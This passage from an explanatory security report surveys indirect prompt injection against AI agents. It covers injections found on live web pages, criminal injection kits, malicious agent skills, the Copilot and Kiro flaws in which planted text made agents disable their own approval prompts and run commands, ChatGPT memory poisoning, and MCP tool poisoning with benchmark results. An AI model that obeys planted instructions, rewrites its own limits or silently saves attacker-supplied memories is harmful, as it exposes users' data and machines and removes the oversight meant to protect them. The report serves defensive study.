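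Many of the genuine injections were mild. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and others were meant to make it add context to a summary or recommend one business over its rivals. Some site owners wanted to keep agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of injections designed to steal data and several designed to delete files from the computer of anyone using an assistant. It judged these crude, mostly the work of individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. It found few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

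Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could come from a small number of sites. The search had large gaps. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and sites that require a login, and a search for known phrases can miss unfamiliar wording. The search also could not cover private email or calendar invitations, which Zenity used in its demonstrations against AI browsers.

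In March 2026 Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published findings from its telemetry, the data that its security systems collect. It sorted the injections by what their authors seemed to want:

| Apparent aim | Share of injections |
|---|---|
| Making the model produce irrelevant output | 28.6% |
| Destroying data | 14.2% |
| Getting past AI content moderation | 9.5% |
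| Promoting a site in AI recommendations | 8.1% |
| Keeping AI systems off a page | 8.1% |
| Making unauthorised payments or purchases | 6.2% |

Unit 42 concludes that indirect injection is "no longer merely theoretical but is being actively weaponized". Google is less alarmed, although both found a mixture of pranks, promotion and crude attempts at harm. They differ partly because Unit 42 rates severity by what an injection is meant to do, regardless of its chance of success. One of its "critical" cases is a request, in the footer of a personal website, for a company's contact data. Another is a threat to wipe the computers of people who scrape the site. Either would be serious if a powerful agent obeyed, but neither looks like part of an organised criminal operation.

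A scam page selling "military glasses" is a better example of criminal use. Its author hid 24 injections in the page, apparently to persuade an AI ad-review system to approve it. The injections were hidden in many different ways, so that one might work if the others failed. Unit 42 reported the page in December 2025 as the first known injection of this kind. It knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-review system.

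Unit 42 describes twelve cases in detail, and they overlap only slightly with the three threats to an agent's access. One page is designed to make an agent start a Google login and buy a paid subscription. Others contain instructions for agents to send money or make purchases, which might require a live session with a payment service. The footer notice is meant to cause excessive data exposure. None of the twelve is designed to change an agent's settings, memory or tools.

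Other companies found clearer attempts at fraud. In April, Forcepoint described ten injections from live web pages, whose aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys programs use to log in to services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign that people were using shared tools.

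Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two real campaigns that Zscaler documented in July. One used a site posing as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other used a site impersonating a cryptocurrency service. The attackers first pushed both sites up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them.

To know whether any agent obeyed an injection found on a page, researchers would need records of what agents did after reading it. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) comes closer to that evidence, reporting that agents installed suspicious code inside corporate networks. On 120 domains, researchers found unclaimed references in llms.txt files, which websites provide for AI systems to read. A criminal could claim one and put malware behind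 it. This wasn't a standard injection, because the danger came from faulty documentation rather than planted instructions. Still, it suggests that agents in real companies do act on what they read online.

### Tools for sale to criminals

Criminals have also begun selling tools for indirect injection. In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint described advertisements and discussions from closed criminal forums in *Notes from Underground*. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. The tools generated emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for agents.

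Most of the examples that Proofpoint examined were attempts at excessive data exposure. An email and a calendar invitation asked for financial data, a PDF asked for spreadsheets, and an advertisement asked for passwords stored in local files. The invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before they accepted it. It also included an instruction for the agent to delete the hidden text afterwards, which would leave the victim with less evidence of what had happened.

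Proofpoint doesn't show that any of the tools worked against a real victim. It considers them experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs as intended. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, also notes that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation. The advertisements are good evidence that some criminals expect a market for these tools, but a seller's claims are weak evidence that the tools work.

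Proofpoint suggests that criminals haven't moved faster because tricking people still works well. The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance fits this explanation. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hackers used a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool, as well as one of Binance's internal AI tools. Attackers who have already broken into a company may be able to give its AI tools orders directly, without hiding them in content the tools read.

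At least one state-aligned group has used injection in a real operation to target defenders' analysis rather than anyone's logins or files. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* described a malicious script containing text meant to interfere with AI systems examining its code. Unit 42 had already seen web pages that set off a model's safety filters so that it would refuse to read them.

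### Malicious skills

The best evidence of widespread malicious text comes from skills, which are folders of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that teach an agent how to do a particular job. An installed skill usually runs with all of the user's permissions. As in other indirect injections, the hostile text comes from a third party, but here the user has chosen to install the skill and wants the agent to follow it. Training a model to distrust instructions in web pages may therefore do little to stop a malicious skill.

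For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries that list skills hosted on GitHub. They searched the scripts and written instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys as bait and recorded what it did. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills that had triggered an alarm and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

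Most of the 157 skills tried to steal data, usually by collecting credentials or by downloading and running further code. A smaller group tried to control the agent by overriding its instructions or safety rules. Some had harmless names, including a calculator skill that gave an attacker remote control of the computer and an email skill that secretly copied every message to an outsider. The skills averaged about four separate faults each. Of these faults, 84% were in the written instructions and documentation rather than in scripts or settings files, so a scanner that checks only program code would miss most of them.

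A single attacker was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills, many of which imitated well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them. The researchers showed that the skills misbehaved in a test environment but didn't count how many people had installed them or lost data.

The 0.16% figure is a minimum. The containers ran each skill for at most 60 seconds, which is too short to catch an attack that waits for a later session. When the researchers checked 413 of the candidates they hadn't confirmed, 1.9% turned out to be attacks they had missed. At that rate, there would be about 80 missed attacks among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% of those checked contained triggers that hadn't gone off during the test, so the true number could be much higher. An earlier study had flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, but it relied on suspicious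 patterns alone, which don't prove an attack because many legitimate tools also read passwords or contact outside servers.

The proportion also varies greatly between registries. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March 2026 that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. These made up about a fifth of the registry. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The study attributes this similarity to a few large campaigns, and describes most of the sample as ordinary software supply-chain abuse in a new setting. The number of malicious skills therefore reflects how easily an attacker can upload copies more than how many attackers there are.

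By July, ESET was also reporting a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets for agents, according to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026).

Some malicious skills attempt self-modification, unlike the twelve web cases from Unit 42. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills, 82 of which hid their real purpose behind a harmless cover story. Most of those 82 stole credentials or installed malware. A few disabled an agent's safety controls, and others planted more hidden skills to preserve the attacker's influence. Removing the original skill might then not be enough, because the agent would still have the hidden ones.

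*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a comparison of three scanners across 67,453 skill versions, which found that a legitimate skill may still be risky if it gives an agent too much authority. A scanner that checks only for malicious intent would approve such a skill. An attacker could then use the skill's permissions through an injection in an email or web page, much as Cline's well-meant bug-report agent gave strangers a way to run commands.

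## A coding assistant that could change its own safety settings

In 2025 researchers used indirect prompt injection to show that text in an ordinary project file could make GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, switch off its own approval prompts. Some malicious skills also switch off an agent's safety controls, but a user has to install them first. The Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773, is one of the clearest cases of self-modification in a deployed product.

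Copilot runs inside code editors, including Visual Studio and Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Microsoft makes both editors and owns GitHub. In agent mode, Copilot can read a project, edit its files and run commands on the developer's computer. It asked for the developer's approval before running a command, but it could create and change files in the project folder without asking. One of those files stored the project's settings, including one that could turn off Copilot's approval prompts.

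### From editing a file to running any command

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025 and later described it in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. An attacker plants instructions in something Copilot will read, such as source code, a web page or a GitHub issue. When the developer asks Copilot about that material, Copilot changes the setting. The change takes effect at once, and Copilot then runs whatever command the planted text contains. Rehberger first had it open the calculator, a harmless way to prove that an attacker could run a program. In a further demonstration, he put the computer under the control of a remote server.

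The setting was experimental, but the standard version of VS Code included it on Windows, macOS and Linux. Changing it had these effects:

| Action by Copilot | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Editing files in the project | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| Running commands on the computer | User must approve | No approval needed |
| Fetching pages from unfamiliar websites | User must approve | No approval needed |
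| Using tools from MCP servers | User must approve | No approval needed |

Copilot could therefore use its permission to edit project files to give itself all the others. VS Code didn't distinguish between edits to the developer's program and edits to Copilot's own permissions.

VS Code showed the developer each edit, with buttons to keep or undo it. But GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the editor had already saved the edit by then, so "keep" did nothing. A GitHub researcher had found a related attack in May 2025. In that test, a GitHub issue led Copilot to change the command that starts an MCP server. The editor reloaded its settings, and the calculator opened before the researcher could review the edit. GitHub traces the problem to the automatic saving, which was deliberate because the agent edits many files step by step.

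The security company Persistent Security also reported the flaw in June. *Part III* describes the company's demonstration, in which the planted text was in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The developer only had to ask Copilot to review the code. The attack worked with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so switching models would not have been a reliable defence.

Persistent Security warned that such an attack could become a worm, because the planted text could include instructions for Copilot to copy it into other projects. Rehberger raised the same possibility. Neither reported such a worm spreading among real developers.

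### Limits that an agent can rewrite

Copilot's approval prompts failed in the situation they were meant for, when an attacker had fooled the model. Any other restriction can fail the same way if the agent can write to wherever it is stored, because an attacker who fools the agent can have it remove the restriction. An agent must therefore not be able to change its own limits, however well its developers have trained it.

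Preventing this takes more than protecting one file. When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information, he pointed out other files that Copilot could edit with similar results. One lists tasks for the editor to run. Another lists MCP servers, and each entry can include a command that starts a program, so adding a server can amount to running code. Developers also often use several agents in the same project, so even if Copilot couldn't edit its own settings, another agent might still be able to change them.

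Criminals already target these files by other means. Tenable, a security company, describes a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud that spreads through registries of software packages. It searches a developer's computer for the settings files of coding assistants, including Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, and adds a command to each that runs the malware every time the developer starts a session. The case shows that attackers value control of an assistant's settings. But the worm edits the files itself, without prompt injection, so it isn't evidence that attackers have fooled agents into doing this.

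### The August 2025 fix and a later bypass

Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix on 12 August 2025. The public record, GCVE (2025), rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10 for severity. The attacker needs no account on the victim's computer, but the victim must do something, such as ask Copilot a question. The record lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although Rehberger and Persistent Security both demonstrated the attack in VS Code.

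According to the same record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of nobody exploiting the flaw a day after it became public. This is reasonable evidence that attackers had not used the flaw before the fix, but little evidence of whether they later attacked people who were slow to update.

GitHub also says that VS Code stopped Copilot from editing files outside the open project, which blocked the version of the attack that GitHub's researcher had found. That restriction alone would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, which used a settings file inside the project. In September 2025, VS Code also began asking for confirmation before Copilot edited certain sensitive files (GitHub, 2025). Another setting lets users choose which files need confirmation. That setting needs the same protection, or an agent could remove files from the list and then edit them without confirmation.

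Someone soon found a way around the fix, and Microsoft published the bypass as CVE-2025-64660 on 20 November 2025, together with a new fix. Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) quotes a post in which the finder writes "I bypassed CVE-2025-53773". It lists a severity of 5.7 and describes the flaw as a way past a security feature. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) lists a severity of 8.0 and describes the flaw as a way to run code, with no known exploitation.

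The lower score covers only unauthorised changes to data, while the higher one also covers theft and disruption. The higher score seems more informative for this kind of flaw, because an attacker changes a settings file for what the agent can do afterwards.

Microsoft has recorded other bypasses of security features in Copilot and its editors. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62453* (2025) lists one from November 2025 with a severity of 5.0, and Mondoo lists one from 2026 with a severity of 8.8. The public descriptions don't identify the features, so it is unclear whether either case involved an agent changing its own limits.

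### IDEsaster

Ari Marzouk, a researcher who seems to have found the original Copilot flaw independently, spent about six months looking for similar problems in other coding tools. Marzouk called the results IDEsaster, after IDE (integrated development environment), a program in which developers write, run and test code. The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had CVE identifiers. The affected products included Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

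The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the editors. A feature that runs a command from a project file is convenient when only the developer edits that file. Once an agent can edit it too, anyone who can influence the agent may be able to choose the command. Each feature can work as designed, so the problem is easy to miss in an ordinary search for bugs.

Marzouk was most surprised that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". This suggests a shared design error more than carelessness at one company. IDEsaster's total of 30 includes data leaks, so it doesn't measure how often agents rewrite their own limits. It also counts a researcher's findings rather than real attacks.

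### AWS Kiro

Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, had two flaws of this kind. Rehberger tested it on its release day, 15 July 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, Kiro could write files without approval, including one that listed the commands it was allowed to run without asking. Planted text could make Kiro add every command to that list. It could also make Kiro add a malicious MCP server to a second file, and the server's code ran as soon as Kiro saved the change.

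Rehberger recommended that Kiro ask before writing files, and that AWS move sensitive settings from the project folder to the user's profile. AWS released a fix in early August. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) says the new version asks for confirmation in Supervised mode, but doesn't say the same of Autopilot, a mode in which Kiro works with less supervision.

In February 2026, Nicole Fishbein of the security company Intezer and Eran Segal of Kodem reported another attack. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a demonstration using a web page that looked like ordinary documentation but contained hidden instructions. Kiro asked to fetch the page, and the user agreed. Kiro then added an MCP server to its settings and started it, which ran the researchers' code. The code collected only the computer's name, the user's name and the operating system type,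 but a real attacker could have run any command available to the user.

Kiro didn't ask for approval before changing the settings. It sometimes showed a warning that they had changed, but it loaded the new settings whatever the user answered. The attack succeeded within one or two attempts in Fishbein's tests, which used Kiro's default settings. Autopilot was the default for folders the user had marked as trusted.

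This time, the settings file was in the user's home folder, outside the project. Rehberger had suggested moving safety settings to such a location, but that helps only if the agent can't write there.

The demonstration is slightly less alarming because the user asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions, which gave the page more authority than a request for a summary would have. Fishbein says routine requests for a summary would also expose users, but the published test used the more permissive wording. Even so, someone who asks for help following documentation has not agreed to let the assistant install a program in response to hidden text.

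AWS told the researchers on 3 April that it had fixed the flaw, and they confirmed that version 0.11.130 was safe from their attack. Fishbein writes that Amazon decided not to issue a CVE. On 2 June, AWS issued one for a closely related flaw that another security company, Cymulate, had reported. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) explains that before version 0.11, Kiro's file-writing tool did not sufficiently restrict access to files that can cause code to run. That description is broad enough to cover Fishbein's attack, so one fix may have dealt with both. GCVE (2026) gives the flaw Cymulate reported a severity of 8.8 and records no exploitation as of publication.

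### Who is responsible for a trusted folder

Microsoft does not accept that every successful injection is a flaw in its product. Part of its argument rests on Workspace Trust, a VS Code feature that prompts users to say whether they trust the people who wrote the files in a folder. If they say no, VS Code opens the folder in restricted mode. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* says that this mode disables agents and by default blocks the terminal, where users type commands. It advises users to stay in restricted mode until they have checked a project for malicious content.

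In 2025 Tenable found that instructions in a file's name could reach Copilot, because VS Code included project file names in the text it gave the model. In the demonstration, Copilot opened the file and ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The method didn't work every time, and some steps needed the user's approval. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Microsoft replied in October that this matched the intended design of Workspace Trust and so was not a security vulnerability. Microsoft did not plan a fix. Tenable argues that users may approve an agent's actions quickly without fully understanding them.

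PromptArmor, another security company, found that Copilot's command-line version could download and run malware without asking for approval. This was possible because the software that decides which commands need approval misread one command hidden inside another. GitHub confirmed the finding but classed it as a known issue that did not pose a significant risk.

A similar argument arose over real attacks that did not involve an AI agent. In January 2026 the security company Jamf described attackers who sent developers malicious projects, often as part of a fake job application. If the victim marked the folder as trusted, VS Code could run commands from the project's task file. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) covers the dispute that followed. Daniel Imms, who works on VS Code, said the attackers got around the protection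 Workspace Trust provides by persuading users to trust the folder. He argued that users bear some responsibility for dismissing a large warning. One critic replied that they had used VS Code for years and still did not know exactly what restricted mode did.

Imms has a point that a code editor must be able to run code, and no warning can list everything that a project and its extensions might do. But Workspace Trust suits agents poorly for two reasons. First, a developer may want an agent's help in checking an unfamiliar project, but has to trust the project before the agent will run. Persistent Security's attack began with a request for this kind of review. Second, the trust question concerns the folder's authors, but an agent may also read web pages, bug reports and tool results by other people, and these can contain hostile instructions even when the developer is right to trust the folder.

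The companies' decisions don't follow a consistent rule. Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773 even though the planted text could be in a folder that the user had trusted. That case may differ from Tenable's because Copilot had removed the approval step, whereas Tenable's attack relied on a careless user. But that doesn't explain GitHub's response to PromptArmor, whose attack also avoided the approval step. AWS issued CVE-2026-5429 for a flaw in Kiro that worked only after the user had trusted the folder.

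In mid-2026, VS Code began letting people browse a new folder safely and decide later whether to trust it, according to GitHub (2026). Fewer people should now approve a folder just to look inside, although they still have to trust it to use an agent.

### How GitHub hardened VS Code

GitHub's researcher found two other ways to make Copilot leak a GitHub access token stored on the developer's computer. In one, a faulty check treated an attacker's web address as belonging to a trusted site. In the other, Copilot didn't ask the user before opening an outside page in a small browser meant for testing local websites. Both attacks started with text planted in a GitHub issue. VS Code now asks the user before the tools used in these attacks open an unfamiliar address.

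GitHub also made the agent's tools more visible and let users choose which ones are available. It added a confirmation step before the agent reads or writes files outside the project, a prompt before an MCP server starts, and policies that let companies disable certain features. These changes don't depend on a model recognising every attack. The researcher found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant of the models tested, but could still trick it reliably.

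Visual Studio Code's current guide, *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, says that requiring confirmation for sensitive edits may not stop commands or other tools from changing the same files, and that modes that approve actions automatically can bypass the confirmation. Once the user trusts a folder, MCP servers listed in the project can also start without a separate prompt, so a single click can approve both the project and the programs it adds to the agent.

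GitHub recommends sandboxing, which restricts the files and network connections a program can use. Running the whole agent in a separate container or cloud machine can keep it away from the developer's own files. VS Code's built-in sandbox is narrower. It covers the commands an agent runs but, according to Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, not the built-in file tools. Copilot used file edits to turn off its approval prompts in 2025. Preventing such edits still depends on VS Code's permission checks and its list of sensitive files.

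## Planted memories and altered tool descriptions

Even an agent that can't edit its settings relies on saved memories and tool descriptions, which outsiders can also change. Both are added to the model's context, near the developer's instructions.

### Rehberger's planted memories

ChatGPT saves memories with a tool. If a user says they like cookies, the model can call the tool, and OpenAI's software stores a note. The software then adds the stored notes to the standing instructions in later conversations. The feature is on by default.

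In May 2024 Rehberger, who later reported the Copilot flaw, showed that a third party's text could also make ChatGPT save notes. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* reports that instructions in a Google document and in an uploaded image both worked. Web pages were harder, because ChatGPT read the page but at first refused to call the memory tool. Rehberger got past this a few times by having ChatGPT either create an image first or wait for a later message from the user. A firm block on the tool would have stopped both tricks, so OpenAI seemed to be relying on a model to recognise the attack.

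The planted text could create dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones. ChatGPT had permission to edit the user's memory, and nothing checked whether the user had asked for the edit. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than as a security vulnerability.

That decision looked worse in September, when Rehberger published an attack that combined planted memories with a data leak. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains how a web page made ChatGPT's macOS app save an instruction to send the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server. The app sent them by loading invisible images whose web addresses contained the text. Because the instruction was in memory, the leak continued in every new conversation.

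OpenAI had introduced a check on such addresses in December 2023, but only for the website. It fixed the macOS app in September 2024, which stopped the leak through images, but websites and documents could still plant memories.

Using a separate model without access to the user's memories to read web pages didn't solve the problem either. When ChatGPT visited a page, this second model, called SearchGPT, read it. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how a comment on a blog or news site could make SearchGPT include instructions in its answer. ChatGPT then followed them, which let Tenable plant and extract memories. Tenable reported this in December 2024. Its advisory lists the flaw as unpatched, but the last entry is from March 2025, so it is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT is still vulnerable.

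Google's Gemini had a similar weakness. Google had restricted Gemini's use of sensitive tools while it processed untrusted text, but Rehberger still planted long-term memories, according to OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory*.

### AgentFlayer and ZombieAgent

At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a set of demonstrated attacks on widely used agents. To attack ChatGPT, the researchers needed only the victim's email address. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* says the researchers took over the victim's sessions, reached files in Google Drive, manipulated ChatGPT's memory and extracted data without any action by the victim. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reports that the access covered past and future conversations.

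The other targets included Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Gemini, Salesforce Einstein and the coding tool Cursor. Salesforce fixed its flaw on 11 July 2025, before the presentation, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. Bargury described the attacks as "working exploits with immediate, real-world consequences", in a press release quoted by eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn*. The attacks were researchers' demonstrations, though, and Zenity's summary gives few details of what Zenity did to ChatGPT's memory.

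*ZombieAgent*, a later demonstration by the security company Radware, explains the steps more fully. It describes attacks on ChatGPT that Radware reported to OpenAI on 26 September 2025. By then OpenAI had added two barriers. A chat that had used a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail) could no longer use memory, and ChatGPT wouldn't open an attacker's web address stored in memory.

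Radware found that the first barrier stopped ChatGPT from using a connector and then memory, but not from reading memory and then using a connector. When a victim shared a file containing hidden instructions, ChatGPT saved two rules in its memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

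The stored rule contained no web address for the second barrier to catch. The address was in the email, and ChatGPT leaked the data by opening addresses the attacker had prepared. An attacker could presumably also change the instructions by sending a new email. In another test, Radware altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025. Radware, which sells protection for agents, doesn't say what changed, so the fix may have blocked only the leak, as OpenAI's 2024 fix did.

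### Why a planted memory lasts and users miss it

Deleting the email that planted a false memory doesn't remove the memory, because the software stores memories separately. The memory may take effect weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with", according to David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

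Saving a note can also hide where it came from. While an agent is reading an email, its software can label the text as coming from a stranger. Once the agent has turned that text into a memory, it may treat the memory as the user's own preference. A record of each note's origin would help, but only if the agent used it when deciding what to trust.

Some planted notes contain no instruction. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter, in which an email says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address. When the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker, who doesn't need any control over the later request. A detector that looks for commands would probably pass the email, because people often send genuine messages like it.

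ChatGPT shows "Memory updated" when it saves something, and a user can click the notice to see what changed. This notice was the main visible sign of Rehberger's attack. It is easy to overlook, and the harm may come long after the user has forgotten the page. An agent working in the background may have nobody watching it.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) presents MemGhost, a method for getting an agent to save a planted note without mentioning it. The researchers built a benchmark of 108 cases and tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used three personal agents, OpenClaw, NanoClaw and Hermes, which store memories in different ways. MemGhost was more reliable than seven earlier methods and worked against defences that filter input, train the model or restrict the system.

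### Companies that plant memories

Businesses already try to plant memories in people's AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies, in web links in email traffic over 60 days. Many websites had put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

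All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some used free tools marketed as a way to improve a site's standing with AI assistants. The most aggressive prompts were meant to save whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory.

In these attempts, unlike in Rehberger's attack, the prompt arrives as the user's own message, as it did in the Agent Builder flaw. Microsoft says results varied between assistants and over time, but it doesn't report how many memories the prompts planted. Its findings are good evidence that people other than researchers try to plant memories, but not that anyone has stolen data this way.

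A biased recommendation can still be harmful if it concerns medicine or money. Microsoft also points out that some of the sites have comment sections. If an assistant has learned to trust a site, it may give more weight to a hostile comment there.

### How a tool description becomes an instruction

Anthropic introduced MCP, the standard for connecting agents to outside tools, in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three parts. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop. Clients inside the host manage the connections to servers, which are outside programs that offer tools.

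When the host connects to a server, the client requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. The client adds this list to the model's context, and the model uses it to choose a tool. The client then sends the model's request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

A tool description can be any length and contain any text. Many legitimate descriptions contain instructions, such as to use a different tool for certain files, so a model can't ignore every instruction in them. In tool poisoning, the tool's maker adds an instruction that serves an attacker.

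Suppose Marta connects her assistant to a tool that looks up sheet music. The tool can't read her mailbox, but its description could contain an instruction to copy her outgoing messages to another address. The assistant already has a mail tool and her login. If it follows the instruction, it sends the copies through the mail tool, and the sheet-music tool never has to run.

Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients and found that five did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content. The MCP specification doesn't require them to. Approval prompts in Claude Desktop and Cline displayed all the details of a tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to see long entries, so stolen data could be out of view.

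### Descriptions that change after approval

A user normally approves a server once, but the client requests its tool list again in later sessions, and the server can then send different descriptions. Researchers call this a rug pull. Reading every description carefully before approving the server doesn't protect the user, because the approval carries over to the new descriptions.

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined eleven software frameworks for building agents, along with a direct connection to OpenAI's interface. None compared a tool's new description with its old one. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that the client store a hash of each description, a short code that changes if the text does, and raise an alert or reject the tool when the hash no longer matches. This would not catch a description that was hostile from the start.

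Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to the maintainers of the MCP software development kit, who rejected the report and replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right that a hostile server can't be relied on to announce its own changes. But a client can compare fingerprints without the server's cooperation, and Huang and colleagues' findings suggest that people reviewing tool calls will miss things.

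The researchers filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain, a popular framework, said its library should pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them. The company behind Haystack, another framework, expects users to vet servers themselves, though it agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

### The MCPTox test

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of tool poisoning. They collected 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers and used language models to help write poisoned descriptions, which they checked by hand. They report 1,348 test cases, but their breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497, and Huang and colleagues quote the total as 1,312.

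In each case, the model received a server's genuine tool descriptions and one poisoned description, followed by an ordinary user request. An attack succeeded if the model tried to use a genuine tool for the attacker's purpose. The researchers recorded the calls that models attempted, so the results measure whether models followed the attacker's instructions more than how much damage was done.

The 20 settings included four sizes of the Qwen3 model, each with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The average success rate was 36.5%. These are the results for the best-known models:

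| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% |
| Phi-4 | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% |
| Mistral | 8.3% |

The most successful attacks, which worked 46.7% of the time on average, changed one detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. Such a change may be harder for a model to recognise because the user did want to send an email.

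Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the poisoned description. In 18.9% of failures, it called the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues didn't count as a success even though the description had influenced the model.

InjecAgent is a test that hides instructions in tool results. When the researchers moved its attacks into tool descriptions, almost none succeeded against Qwen3-8B. Tool results arrive last and concern the current task, whereas a description is one of many that the model receives at the start. A poisoned description works better if the attacker specifies when the instruction applies and gives a plausible reason for it.

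Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible because they follow instructions better. The strongest evidence is that switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate for every size of Qwen3, by between 22 and 35 percentage points. The evidence on size is mixed. With reasoning on, the rates were 41.8% for the 8B version, 27.1% for 14B, 58.5% for 32B and 50.6% for 235B. Comparisons between companies' models are even weaker evidence, since the models differ in training as well as ability.

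### Retests in 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a new test in July 2026, with 45 scenarios of their own, 18 models and 12 configurations. Their tools really ran, and a server recorded any data that arrived. The overall success rate was 22.9%, but the models varied enormously:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
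| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. A more capable model therefore isn't necessarily more susceptible. The developer's training seems to matter more, as Shaikh and Montaruli suggest. However, the scenarios were based on published techniques that some models may have seen in training.

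The results of the two tests are not directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the later test, but the tests used different attacks, surrounding software and definitions of success, and possibly different versions of the model.

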